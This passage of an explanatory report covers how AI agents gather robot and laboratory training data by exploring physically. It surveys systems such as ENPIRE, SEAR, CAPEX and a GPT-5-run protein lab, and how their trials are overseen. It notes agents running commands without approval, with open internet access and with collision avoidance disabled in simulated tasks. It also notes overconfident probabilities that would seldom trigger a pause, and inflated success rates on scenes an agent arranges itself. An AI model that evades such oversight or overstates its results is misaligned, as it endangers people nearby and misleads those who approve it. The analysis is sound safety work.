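# Safe exploration by AI agents that gather training data in the physical world

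## Why robots lack training data, and what exploration means

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm in the process. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the results. It now matters in practice for robots and for self-driving laboratories, automated labs where software chooses each experiment based on earlier results. Both are short of data, and AI agents have begun to collect more by choosing and running physical trials themselves. The most informative trials are those whose outcomes nobody can predict, and some of them cause harm.

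### Why text was easier

A language model learns by predicting text. Training software shows the model the beginning of an existing passage, compares the model's guess at the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. The passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply it. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) taken from the internet, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated the whole stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens.

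A robot runs on a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. To train one, engineers need examples that pair the camera images and joint positions at one moment with the movement that came next. The web has almost no such examples. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the web's text and images contain no robot actions, no sensor readings that change over time and no interaction with the physical world. Someone has to move a machine, or at least a hand with sensors on it, through the task and record what happens, so ten seconds of pouring gives ten seconds of data.

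### How large the gap is

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data known at the time held about one year of recordings, and many robots and operators had needed most of a year to produce it. At that pace, a robot equivalent of ChatGPT's training set would take about 100,000 years to collect. The estimate treats an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of robot motion and assumes that the pace of collection stays at its 2025 level.

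The essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* counts tokens instead. Its target is the two trillion tokens behind Llama 2, a language model from Meta. A robot that yields ten useful tokens a second, day and night, would need about 6,300 years. No robot works without pause or meets something worth learning every second, so the essay multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. It then shrinks the number again, with a fleet of 1,000 robots, ten years of simulated data for each robot-year and ten years of video of people:

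70,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years

Those last two factors are the weak ones. The essay concedes that the hard part of robotics might be the contact between gripper and object, and if it is, simulation and video cannot replace robot data at that rate.

Companies prefer to measure data in hours. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm BrainCo that the world had 500,000 hours of high-quality data in early 2026, while a general-purpose model needs 10 million. (Gasgoo calls this a gap of more than 99 percent, but it is 95 percent by these figures.) Maoqing Yao, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, estimated the amount of physical data at one twenty-thousandth of what language models have. This may be the same estimate in another form, since Gasgoo equates the 100 trillion tokens used to train a leading language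 model with 10 billion hours of speech, and a twenty-thousandth of that is 500,000 hours.

Estimates of how much robot data training requires and how much exists are both uncertain. Goldberg's 100,000 years equal nearly 900 million hours, about ninety times BrainCo's estimate of what training requires. The supply depends on what counts as robot data. Generalist's *GEN-1* announcement of April 2026 claims over half a million hours for that company alone, all from devices that people wore. Five months earlier, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Most of those who quote such numbers sell robots or robot data. In Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), an account of a closed-door meeting of Chinese practitioners, one of them, Peng Pai, admits that many of the targets were converted from language-model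 token counts and that nobody can yet verify or refute them.

Peng also doubted that hours were the right measure. A robot vehicle that covers 100 kilometres of empty road at midday may learn almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a market crossing can cause its laser sensor and cameras to give conflicting readings. Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026) reported in November that many robot models still train on too narrow a range of settings.

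### Where robot data comes from

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while software records data from its joints and cameras. In Potter's example, an operator uses two robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass. A model then learns to predict the operator's next movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The recordings fit the robot's body because they come from the robot itself. But they are slow to make, because each robot needs its own operator and some tasks need a second person to reset the scene.

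*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, an analysis from July 2026, uses AgiBot's disclosures to estimate the cost of collecting robot data. The company's open dataset of about a million recordings amounts to 2,976 hours, or 10.7 seconds per recording. A busy station at its data factory produced about 36 minutes of data a day, while the average for the building was nearer 7 minutes per robot. Labour and wear on the robot cost 740 to 890 yuan (roughly $110 to $130) per usable hour at the busy station, and 4,000 yuan or more at the average rate. Both rates come from press reports, but the higher cost is better supported because it is based on about nine months of the factory's output, while the lower one is based on one good day at one station. Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour. The data also have gaps. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and robot makers quoted in Yicai Global's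 *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) said that collection sites lack the complexity of real factories. Even with a person at the controls, accidents happen when the operator forgets about the robot and makes a sudden movement that it cannot follow.

Training data can also be collected without a robot, by recording people. Scroll.in describes a woman in China who films her own housework for 20 yuan ($3) an hour. Shooting such footage costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing it costs 500 to 700, according to an unnamed industry expert in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Generalist trained its base model on human recordings with no robot data, then added about one hour of robot data per task. The average success rate on a set of simple tasks, such as folding boxes, was 99 percent, compared with 19 percent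 without the human recordings. These are the company's own tests, and it says that other tasks fell short. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned from both first-person video and teleoperation, and can control robots on basic tasks without further training, according to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. But a film of a hand contains no motor commands or measure of grip force. Karl Pertsch, who helped to organise the shared dataset Open X-Embodiment, told Davison in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that human data alone is "not a silver bullet" for fine control.

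Simulated robots break nothing and cost little to run. One Chinese vendor in Gasgoo's survey advertises simulated data at 0.5% to 5% of the usual cost. Simulation has worked well for robots that walk or fly but much less well for robots that handle objects, because friction and small deformations are hard to model. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves on a physical robot.

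Robots already at work produce data as a by-product, but the data is repetitive. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth in four years from machines that sort packages. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* describes the posture of a two-armed mobile robot with 18 numbers and adds six for each object in reach. If each number can take ten values, a scene with one object has 10^24 possible arrangements, and a scene with ten objects has 10^78, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. Few of these arrangements matter in practice, but a robot that does one job well will seldom encounter new ones that do. The essay concludes that data collectors must seek out unfamiliar situations.

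The remaining source of data is the robot's own trials, in which it attempts a task without an operator and records what happened, including failures. This removes the need for one operator per robot, and the recordings show what the robot's own mistakes lead to, which demonstrations by a skilled operator mostly leave out. Vedder argues that robots will need this kind of practice, as language models did, because imitation alone leaves them unreliable and people cannot correct every policy on every new task. He wants most of it to happen in simulation. Others run it on real machines, in some cases with coding agents (language models that write and revise the control programs) in charge of the fleet. Trials on real machines take robot time, cause wear, and require work to reset the scene and judge the result. They also run without an operator who could anticipate how a motion will end.

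### How an arm learns to pour

Suppose a robot arm has to fill a glass from a jug. The state s of the arm and its surroundings at any instant includes the joint angles, the camera image and the reading of a scale under the glass. An action a is the next small movement. The policy, written π(s) → a, picks an action for every state. A trial starts with the full jug on the table and ends when the arm sets it down again. A success judge, here a short program that reads the scale, then calculates a reward, for example one point for each millilitre in the glass minus three points for each millilitre on the table. Training software changes the policy to make movements that led to high rewards more likely. Before the next trial, a person or a second machine performs the reset by emptying the glass, drying the table and refilling the jug.

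Suppose the arm has tried two tilting speeds. Slow pouring earns 120 points on average, and medium pouring earns 160. It has never poured fast. If it always repeats the best choice it knows, it will never find out whether fast pouring earns 190 points or spills the water. To find out, it has to explore, which means using some trials for actions whose results are uncertain.

In information theory, the outcome of a trial that succeeds with probability p provides, on average, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information. This is 0.08 bits at p = 0.99 and 1 bit, about twelve times as much, at p = 0.5. An agent that seeks data efficiently will therefore tend to choose trials whose outcomes it cannot predict.

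Standard exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Epsilon-greedy picks a random action in a fixed share of cases. R-max treats every untried action as excellent until experience shows otherwise, which would send the arm straight to the fast pour. They added that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random movement, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can go further. But an uncertain outcome need not be dangerous. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little knowledge to see which is safer.

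### The problem as posed in 2016

A program playing a video game can at worst lose points and start again. If a robot arm spills water while pouring, it may need a minute to wipe it up. But if the water is boiling and someone's hand is next to the glass, the spill could cause a burn that no reset can undo.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They asked how to keep exploratory actions from having harmful or irreversible consequences that "outweigh the long-term value of exploration". That wording allows some damage if the robot learns enough from it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is stricter and calls for agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning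 period as well as in normal operation. Anyone who approves trials has to choose between judging how many broken grippers a skill is worth, as the 2016 version requires, and having somebody write the constraints down, as the 2017 version requires.

Engineers often write safety rules into a robot by hand. A learning helicopter, for example, can have a fixed rule that overrides its policy and makes it climb whenever it is too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach worked well where only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, but they doubted that it would work for a power grid or a search-and-rescue mission.

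A robot can cause harm while it is learning or later, when it uses the finished policy. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the research accordingly into safe exploration and safe execution. A robot arm learning to serve tea might scald three people during training and nobody afterwards, while another might train harmlessly with cold water and then scald a customer. Tests of the finished policy would catch only the second arm, because the first does its harm before the tests are run. For a robot that keeps learning at work, the two problems overlap because it explores while doing its job.

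At least five kinds of harm can come out of a physical trial:

- People get hurt, when an arm hits them, crushes a hand or presses too hard.
- Equipment breaks. Sharp impacts and sustained pressure both damage tools and workpieces, and a robot that wrecks its own gripper also stops producing data.
- A fire starts or something toxic escapes. The mop in the outlet is the household case; in a self-driving laboratory it might be a mixture that heats up faster than its vessel can cool.
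- The product itself is dangerous. A chemistry trial can go exactly to plan and leave a poison or an explosive in the flask, with no sensor registering a fault.
- The data are false. If the jug hides a puddle from the camera that judges success, a spill enters the training set as a good pour, and later policies learn to spill.

### Who or what should oversee the trials

An exploring agent, the AI system that decides which trials to run, will propose far more trials than laboratories used to plan by hand. There are five main views on how to determine which trials go ahead and how to stop those that go wrong. The first is that exploration belongs in simulation, and the physical machine should repeat only what has already worked there. The second is that engineers should mathematically define a safe set of states, and a safety filter between the agent and the machine should block or correct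 any command that would take the machine outside that set. The third is that a person must be able to stop, correct or take over a trial, because people notice dangers that no one thought to specify. The fourth is that other AI models should screen and watch the trials, because they are too many and too fast for people to follow. The fifth is that some trials will go wrong whatever the agent or its overseers do, so trials should take place at a contained site, under a licence with written operating limits on materials, speeds and temperatures.

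## Physical experiments that AI agents already run

Every physical trial involves at least five decisions: what the goal is, what to try next, how to reset the scene, whether the trial succeeded and when to stop it. By 2004, laboratory robots were choosing some of their own experiments, but people had selected the apparatus and written the software. In 2026, research teams gave AI agents more of the work, including writing the programs that move the robots and, in one case, the program that evaluates the result.

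Engineers developed coding agents for software, where tests cost almost nothing and agents can repeat them immediately under the same conditions. For a robot, someone has to build an equivalent way to test. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists six things a physical task needs: an explicit success criterion, an account of how results vary between trials, a reset procedure, a budget for costly tests, limits on unsafe commands and a statement of what the agent can observe. For instance, an instruction to open a drawer usually leaves out how far the drawer must open and what counts as finishing safely.

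AI agents already run physical experiments on a wide range of machines. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) collects examples from legged robots, flying robots, robot arms in homes, and laboratories that run their own experiments.

### ENPIRE: coding agents on a robot fleet

ENPIRE, built by NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, hands over most of the five decisions at once. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, describe eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, a set of cameras, one workstation and its own coding agent. The system has four modules:

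- Environment (EN) resets the scene, scores each trial and limits how the arms can move.
- Policy Improvement (PI) lets the agent change the training code and start new training.
- Rollout (R) runs a policy on one or more robots and records the result.
- Evolution (E) is the research itself: agents read logs and papers, borrow one another's ideas and revise their methods.

People do most of their work in the first of two stages. They choose the task and record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. A coding agent then writes the success judge, a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a zip tie, the judge uses two camera views to check whether the strap passes through the head. For a pin, it combines the camera image with the gripper's height and the force on the gripper. The team tests the zip-tie judge on labelled recordings that the agent cannot train on. The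 agent also writes a reset program, which might pull a graphics card out of its socket and return it to a starting position. After people assess both programs and the agent revises them, the team locks them so that agents in the second stage can use them but not change them.

In the second stage, each agent receives written instructions to reach 100 percent success over 50 consecutive trials, try several learning methods and watch what the other agents are doing. The agent forms a hypothesis, edits the training code, starts a trial and studies the video and scores before its next change. Agents share code through Git, a system for sharing versions of programs. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page charts one run in which the agents spent about three hours trying more than 80 ideas for inserting pins. The most useful idea, keeping a policy close to recorded demonstrations while it learned by trial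 and error, raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points.

The robots had to push a T-shaped block onto a target (a standard test called Push-T), insert pins into 4 mm holes, seat a graphics card in a motherboard and cut the tail off a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved Push-T in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95 percent success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the physical robot, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction and object movements that vary from trial to trial.

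They also ran an easier physical version of Push-T. Codex with GPT-5.5 was the fastest, and Opus 4.7 did worse inside Codex than inside Claude Code, so the software around a model matters as well as the model. An agent can also improve a robot that it cannot directly watch. Codex could solve this version without seeing any images, by working from logs and from code it wrote to extract information from the camera.

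### What 99 percent success means

The paper's summary gives a 99 percent success rate, which is listed on NVIDIA's project page as "99% pass@8". This measure counts a robot as successful if it completes the task within eight tries, so a robot that spilled water seven times and filled the glass on the eighth would score the same as one that never spilled.

If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability p, a 99 percent score would require only a 44 percent chance per try:

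1 − (1 − p)^8 = 0.99, so p ≈ 0.44

ENPIRE's tries are not independent, because the policy can respond to what went wrong, so 44 percent is not an estimate of its single-try success rate. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that useful robots must be able to recover from mistakes. That argument is reasonable when a pin misses its hole, but the measure is a poor one for safety, since any of the failed tries could have caused damage.

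The score is also higher than it would be if the robot had to do the whole task, because the reset places it just before the hardest part. For example, the robot may start with a pin already held above the hole, so the trial mostly tests the insertion. The agents were instructed to reach 50 successes in a row, but even that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

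Eight robots with eight agents solved tasks a little over twice as fast as one robot with one agent. The time to solve Push-T fell from about five hours to two, and the time for pin insertion fell from more than 90 minutes to about 40. With more robots, each robot spent more time idle while its agent read the other agents' work, and the agents' token use grew faster than the number of robots.

### ENPIRE's safeguards

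Xiao and colleagues describe two main physical safeguards. Software confines each arm to a permitted region and restricts its motion, and any violation ends the trial as a failure and starts an automatic reset. A cap on the gripper's torque limits how hard it can squeeze, so in a bad contact the gripper stalls before anything breaks. They call this cap essential because the fleet runs with "no human in the loop to intervene".

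Both safeguards mainly protect the equipment. The limit applies to the arm's own position and motion, so a hand inside the permitted region would not trigger it. After a violation, the arm starts moving again by itself, which makes sense if a pin has slipped but could hurt someone who has reached in to fix the pin. The coding agent also helps write the limits during the first stage, although people assess its work.

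Each agent works in a sandbox restricted to one code repository. The team let the agents run commands there without asking a person to approve each one, and gave them unrestricted internet access. In separate simulated kitchen tasks, the agents could turn off collision avoidance for short movements that require contact. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether agents on the physical stations could do the same.

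The paper gives no numerical limits for speed or force and mentions no fence, emergency stop or sensor to detect people. It also does not report how often the arms exceeded their limits, what they damaged or how often someone had to help. People were involved in some way, since the acknowledgements list five who operated the fleet. The paper reports measured success rates, but it supports the safety of unattended operation only with an argument from the system's design.

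*SimEX* (2026) says such systems depend on "carefully engineered physical harnesses" for resets, success checks and safety monitoring. Each new task needs its own harness, so people's work has shifted from running trials to preparing for them.

### Practice on scenes the agent sets up itself

Later agents have taken over more of that preparation. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a two-arm robot and five tasks, such as putting a banana into a bowl and standing a cup upright. The agents also had to learn the reverse of each task, such as taking the banana out again. An external evaluator compared images from before and after each attempt. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row or 12 hours. A person then set up new scenes and confirmed the evaluator's verdicts.

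Success rates were higher during practice than on the new scenes. An agent that resets its own workspace also determines which situations it practises on, so its success rate describes only those situations. Anyone who uses that rate to approve a robot for wider use should first test the robot on scenes that somebody else has arranged.

Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of controlling the robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41 percent when it wrote a program in advance and 88 percent when it chose each command live, though the live score comes from five scenes per task instead of ten. Live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for finished programs. Live control is also harder to oversee, because a person can read and test a finished program before the arm moves but can't review live commands before the trial starts.

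### GPT-5 in a protein laboratory

A laboratory experiment in a small plastic well needs no reset because the next one starts in a clean well, which makes it easier to run thousands of them. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran experiments this way to study cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without growing living cells. The mixture contains DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The best recipe is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another.

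The researchers set the goal of making a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each with four copies of 78 recipes plus controls. A program checked every design, and Ginkgo's software turned the accepted ones into instructions for robots, which dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 analysed the readings, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next batch. The team completed six rounds in six months.

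*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports a cost of $422 per gram, 40 percent below the $698 of the best earlier recipe. The yield per litre rose by 27 percent. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The paper gives similar totals for the whole project but lists 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds.

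The 40 percent figure comes from comparing a new measurement with a published one, the $698 from the earlier team's own data. Staff tested the new recipe by hand in small tubes, after tests on automated plates had identified promising candidates. It is also hard to tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5, because costs fell sharply in the fourth round, after staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract and had given GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record. OpenAI cautions that the result covers one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, six had yields high enough to detect in a standard laboratory test.

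### What the laboratory's checks caught

A program screened GPT-5's designs for plate layout, controls, number of replicates, available ingredients and permitted volumes. GPT-5 had to produce twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed this screening. Of the 480 plates that passed and were run, Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two (0.4 percent).

In one, GPT-5 tried to change the required volume of a base ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. The team then added a check against this. In the other, the code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, which left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed. This error ruined one plate, but the same thousandfold error could be dangerous in a laboratory that mixes reactive chemicals, and a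 program that checks only whether the machines can carry out a design might miss it.

The main physical safeguard was that GPT-5 could combine only ingredients the staff had stocked. It proposed more than 20 additions, and people bought those that were commercially available. The team also chose not to let GPT-5 write the instructions for the laboratory machines, so it could vary the recipe but not the procedure.

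Smith and colleagues report that Ginkgo's staff wrote every machine protocol, diluted or reformulated stock solutions when early results varied too much, tested the new solutions by hand and changed how they made the bacterial extract. Yet their paper describes human intervention as "largely limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. OpenAI acknowledges that the work required human oversight for protocol improvements and the handling of ingredients. It also notes that a model able to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity.

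### CAPEX: a language model as demonstrator

An AI model can also replace the human teleoperator. In *CAPEX*, Aarya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra perform tasks with a robot and used its successful attempts to train smaller policies, which are faster and cheaper to run.

A person provides the instruction and sets up the scene. GPT-6 Astra uses the camera images to propose a series of gripper positions, each with a probability that the robot will reach it. A second program corrects these probabilities using the results of earlier attempts. The robot moves to the first position and continues until the corrected probability for the next one falls below 0.5. The model then makes a new plan from new images. A movement also counts as failed if the arm stalls or the controller stops it on contact.

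The correction was necessary because the model was overconfident. It gave its movements an average 94 percent probability of success, but the robot reached only 70 percent of the positions. None of the 8,458 movements the robot made had a stated probability below 50 percent. The threshold cut short only 0.4 percent of plans when the program had no earlier results for correcting the model's figures, compared with 43.9 percent when it did. Correction reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success from 24 percentage points to 5. An overseer who wanted the robot to pause whenever the model was unsure would need a similar correction, because the model's own figures would almost never trigger a pause.

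In simulation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 45 of 360 attempts at kitchen tasks when it chose one position at a time. With CAPEX it succeeded in 193 of 360, and the cost of each successful demonstration fell from $9.15 to $1.83. On a physical two-arm robot that put food on a plate and passed a bowl from one gripper to the other, success rose from 18 of 40 attempts to 40 of 42. The method's success depends heavily on the model. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in only 5 of 350 simulated attempts.

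The evidence that these demonstrations make good training data is weaker. On a physical arm, policies trained on 20 model-made demonstrations per task succeeded in 8 of 30 trials with one training method and 4 of 30 with another. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 30 and 3 of 30, respectively. These differences are too small to show that either source is better, and all four policies failed most of the time. In simulation, human demonstrations had a modest advantage, which nearly disappeared when policies that started from scratch were trained for longer. The advantage remained for a policy that had already trained on human data, which succeeded 71 percent of the time with human demonstrations and 56 percent with model-made ones.

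CAPEX removes the need for skill at the controls, but Aarya and colleagues still needed people to reset the physical scenes and judge success. A successful demonstration took less than two minutes to collect, so a person had to be available for each robot almost continuously.

### Learning from a robot's own failures

A recording of a failed trial doesn't show what the robot should have done. People can supply the correction, but they have to watch the robot to do it. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, a method that generates corrections automatically.

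The researchers first trained three models on about a million video samples of people: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts what an action will do, and a value model that estimates how close a situation is to success. An AI model then proposed simple interactions, such as closing a drawer, and the robot made about 400 attempts in three hours. The data from these attempts was used to adapt the dynamics and value models to the robot's body. For each target task, people recorded 25 demonstrations. The robot then completed two rounds of 20 trials, and all three models learned from each round.

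After a failure, the software looks for a similar moment in a successful trial and uses it to generate several alternative actions. The dynamics model predicts the outcome of each action, the value model ranks the predicted outcomes, and the best action becomes a training example. The robot does not have to try every alternative physically, which saves time and avoids some risky trials.

Average success on seven tasks rose from 40 to 81 percent, with 15 test trials per task. To check the corrections directly, the researchers recreated 30 failed situations and tried three alternative actions in each. The top-ranked action led to recovery in 19 cases, the middle-ranked in 10 and the lowest-ranked in only one. The ranking was therefore informative, although the top-ranked action still failed in more than a third of cases.

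The method is least reliable after a failure that irreversibly changes the scene. The researchers examined 37 failed trials, and in eight of them the robot could no longer complete the task. The software should have rejected all corrections for these eight trials, but it used 18 percent of their video frames for training. Corrections from those frames made up about 7 percent of all corrections. The value model did not always detect irreversible failures, which a safety system would also need to do.

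The team's project page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), describes the improvement as happening "without human intervention". According to the paper, people reset every scene during the improvement rounds and labelled the outcomes, but they did not correct the robot's movements.

People can also prepare a robot for its mistakes before it starts to practise. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one person operated a robot while another disturbed the scene, for example by taking a packed item out of its box. The disturbances had to be reversible, and the operator carried on without a reset. In physical grocery packing, the resulting data contained 125 distinct transitions between situations, compared with 72 in the same amount of ordinary demonstration data.

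Training on this data between general pretraining and task-specific training raised success in simulated packing from 54.7 to 69.7 percent. The policies also needed fewer trials to collect successful experience when they later practised on their own. People made every decision during data collection, and the robot could then start exploring on its own with more ways to recover.

### A library robot that collects data at work

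A robot can gather useful data with very little exploration. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), Grannen, Pan and colleagues sent a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera through Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks. It followed a preset routine, moving 30 cm at a time and photographing every shelf, and a vision-language model identified the books. Software compared the model's answers with the library catalogue and kept 5,019 of 8,232 labelled images. The team then trained the model further on those images.

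The model's accuracy rose from about 32 percent to 71.8 percent on 71 test images that people had labelled by hand. It also improved at reading difficult English and Chinese text elsewhere. The robot scanned 2,103 shelves in 40 hours, a job that librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. People intervened 26 times, usually because the robot had drifted from the centre of the aisle. Twelve of these interventions were on one day, when the robot encountered unusually short shelves.

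This was a much easier safety problem than ENPIRE's because the robot handled no books and chose none of its own movements, and the catalogue provided a check that did not depend on the model. Grannen and colleagues avoided most of the danger of exploration by collecting photographs of shelves, which do not require it. Such photographs can teach a model to read but cannot teach a robot to grasp.

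### Which decisions people have handed over

People set the overall goal in every system described here. They have most readily let agents choose the actions, but people still handle resets and judgements unless someone has built a program to do so for the particular task. The published accounts give the least detail about stopping a trial. Grannen and colleagues count how often people stepped in, while the others mostly describe automatic limits or do not say who could stop the machine.

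| System | Who sets the goal | Who chooses what to try | What resets the scene | What judges success | What can stop or block a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | People | Coding agents | Program written by an agent and assessed by people | Program written by an agent and assessed by people | Motion limits and a gripper force cap; no human role described |
| SEAR, physical robot | People | Language-model agent | The agent, using a reset task it has learned | External evaluator; a person confirms the final tests | Practice ends after ten successes in a row (on most tasks) or 12 hours |
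| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, from ingredients that people stock | Fresh plates, with materials loaded by people | Fluorescence reader and analysis software | Program that rejects invalid designs before they run |
| CAPEX, physical robots | People | GPT-6 Astra | People | People | Controller that halts on contact or a stall |
| Dynamics-Guided Action Correction | People | The robot's policy, within tasks chosen by people | People | People | Not described; people make no corrections during trials |
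| Library robot | People | Preset routine | None needed | Comparison with the library catalogue | People, who intervened 26 times in two weeks |

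## The view that exploration belongs in simulation

On this view, a robot should make its dangerous mistakes in simulation, and physical trials should only confirm what it has learned there. A simulated arm can pour boiling water over a simulated hand a million times without hurting anyone, and the software resets the scene immediately after each spill.

The argument is stronger for trial-and-error learning. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that a learner has to reach harmful states before it can learn to avoid them. The learner may also need millions of attempts, and *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (Rudin, 2026) says that making them on physical robots "destroys hardware and takes years". Simulated robots can practise in parallel, and a developer can add more practice by buying more processors.

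Many supporters of this view have money at stake. Rudin runs Flexion, which builds software for moving policies from simulation to humanoid robots. He helped write the simulators Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab at NVIDIA, whose venture arm has invested in Flexion. NVIDIA supplies both the simulators and the processors that run them. Its page *Robotics and Edge AI* presents the robotics company Skild AI as a partner that trains with these tools, but in a July 2025 release on Business Wire, Skild described training first on simulation and videos of people, then on "targeted real-world data".

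### Fitting a simulator to a robot

A physics simulator calculates each moment from the one before, using numbers such as mass, friction and motor strength. Engineers can weigh a robot's arm, but they have to estimate how much its joints stick. In system identification, they record the physical robot as it moves, replay the same commands in the simulator under many settings, and keep the settings that best reproduce the recording. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They adjusted the model's centre of mass, its weight and the response of each of its 23 joints. The method can correct only the numbers the engineers thought to include, so if a loose cable tugs at the robot's wrist and the simulator has no cable, no setting will reproduce the tug.

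Domain randomization avoids the need to find a single correct setting. Before each simulated trial, the software draws new values from a chosen range, so the policy might handle a light mug on a sticky table and then a heavy mug on a slippery one. A policy that copes with the whole range should also cope with the real table, if that table falls within it. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a policy trained this way cleared obstacles with a real excavator in more than 90 percent of attempts. Without the main randomization, success stayed below 20 percent.

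Choosing the ranges takes skill. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that both randomization and system identification take considerable manual effort, which limits how many tasks they can cover. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real robot, while one that is too wide can produce an overly cautious policy. Gao and colleagues found existing randomized policies too conservative for agile movements such as jumping.

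A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings of a robot to predict what will follow each action, so it needs no hand-written physics. A policy can then practise inside the predictions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared policies in such a model and on a real robot, starting from the same 20 scenes for each task. Policies that did better in the model also tended to do better in reality, although the model's scores were slightly too high. The scenes came from the same distribution as the model's training data, so the comparison does not show how well the model predicts unfamiliar situations, which an exploring agent would seek out.

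### Language models that set up the training

Someone still has to write the reward and choose the randomization ranges. Language models began to take over this work with Eureka, in which a model writes a reward program, training software uses it to produce a policy, and the model revises the program after reading the results. DrEureka extended the method in 2024 by having the language model also propose the randomization ranges. The model's choice of ranges also determines which physical conditions the policy never encounters in training.

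*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the remaining work. A main agent divides a request such as "stack these cubes" among specialized agents, which install the simulator, build the scene, write the reward, set the randomization and tune the learning algorithm. Each stage has to pass a check before the next begins. One check sends random commands to the simulated arm and confirms that the gripper reaches the commanded positions. Given recordings from a real robot, HARBOR also searches for the physics settings that best match them.

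Li and colleagues compared HARBOR with Eureka, giving both the same language model and the same amount of time. Eureka never succeeded at stacking three cubes or putting a cube into a drawer, while HARBOR's policies succeeded in 89 and 94 percent of simulated trials, respectively. HARBOR's agents detected from the robot's behaviour that it was not lifting the cube high enough and was hitting the drawer. Success at stacking also depended on advice people had written beforehand about rewarding a long task in stages.

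These tools let a coding agent explore with very little physical risk, but they require computing time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that one run of Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes training environments, costs about $15 in model fees and uses eight graphics processors for a day.

### What robots have learned in simulation

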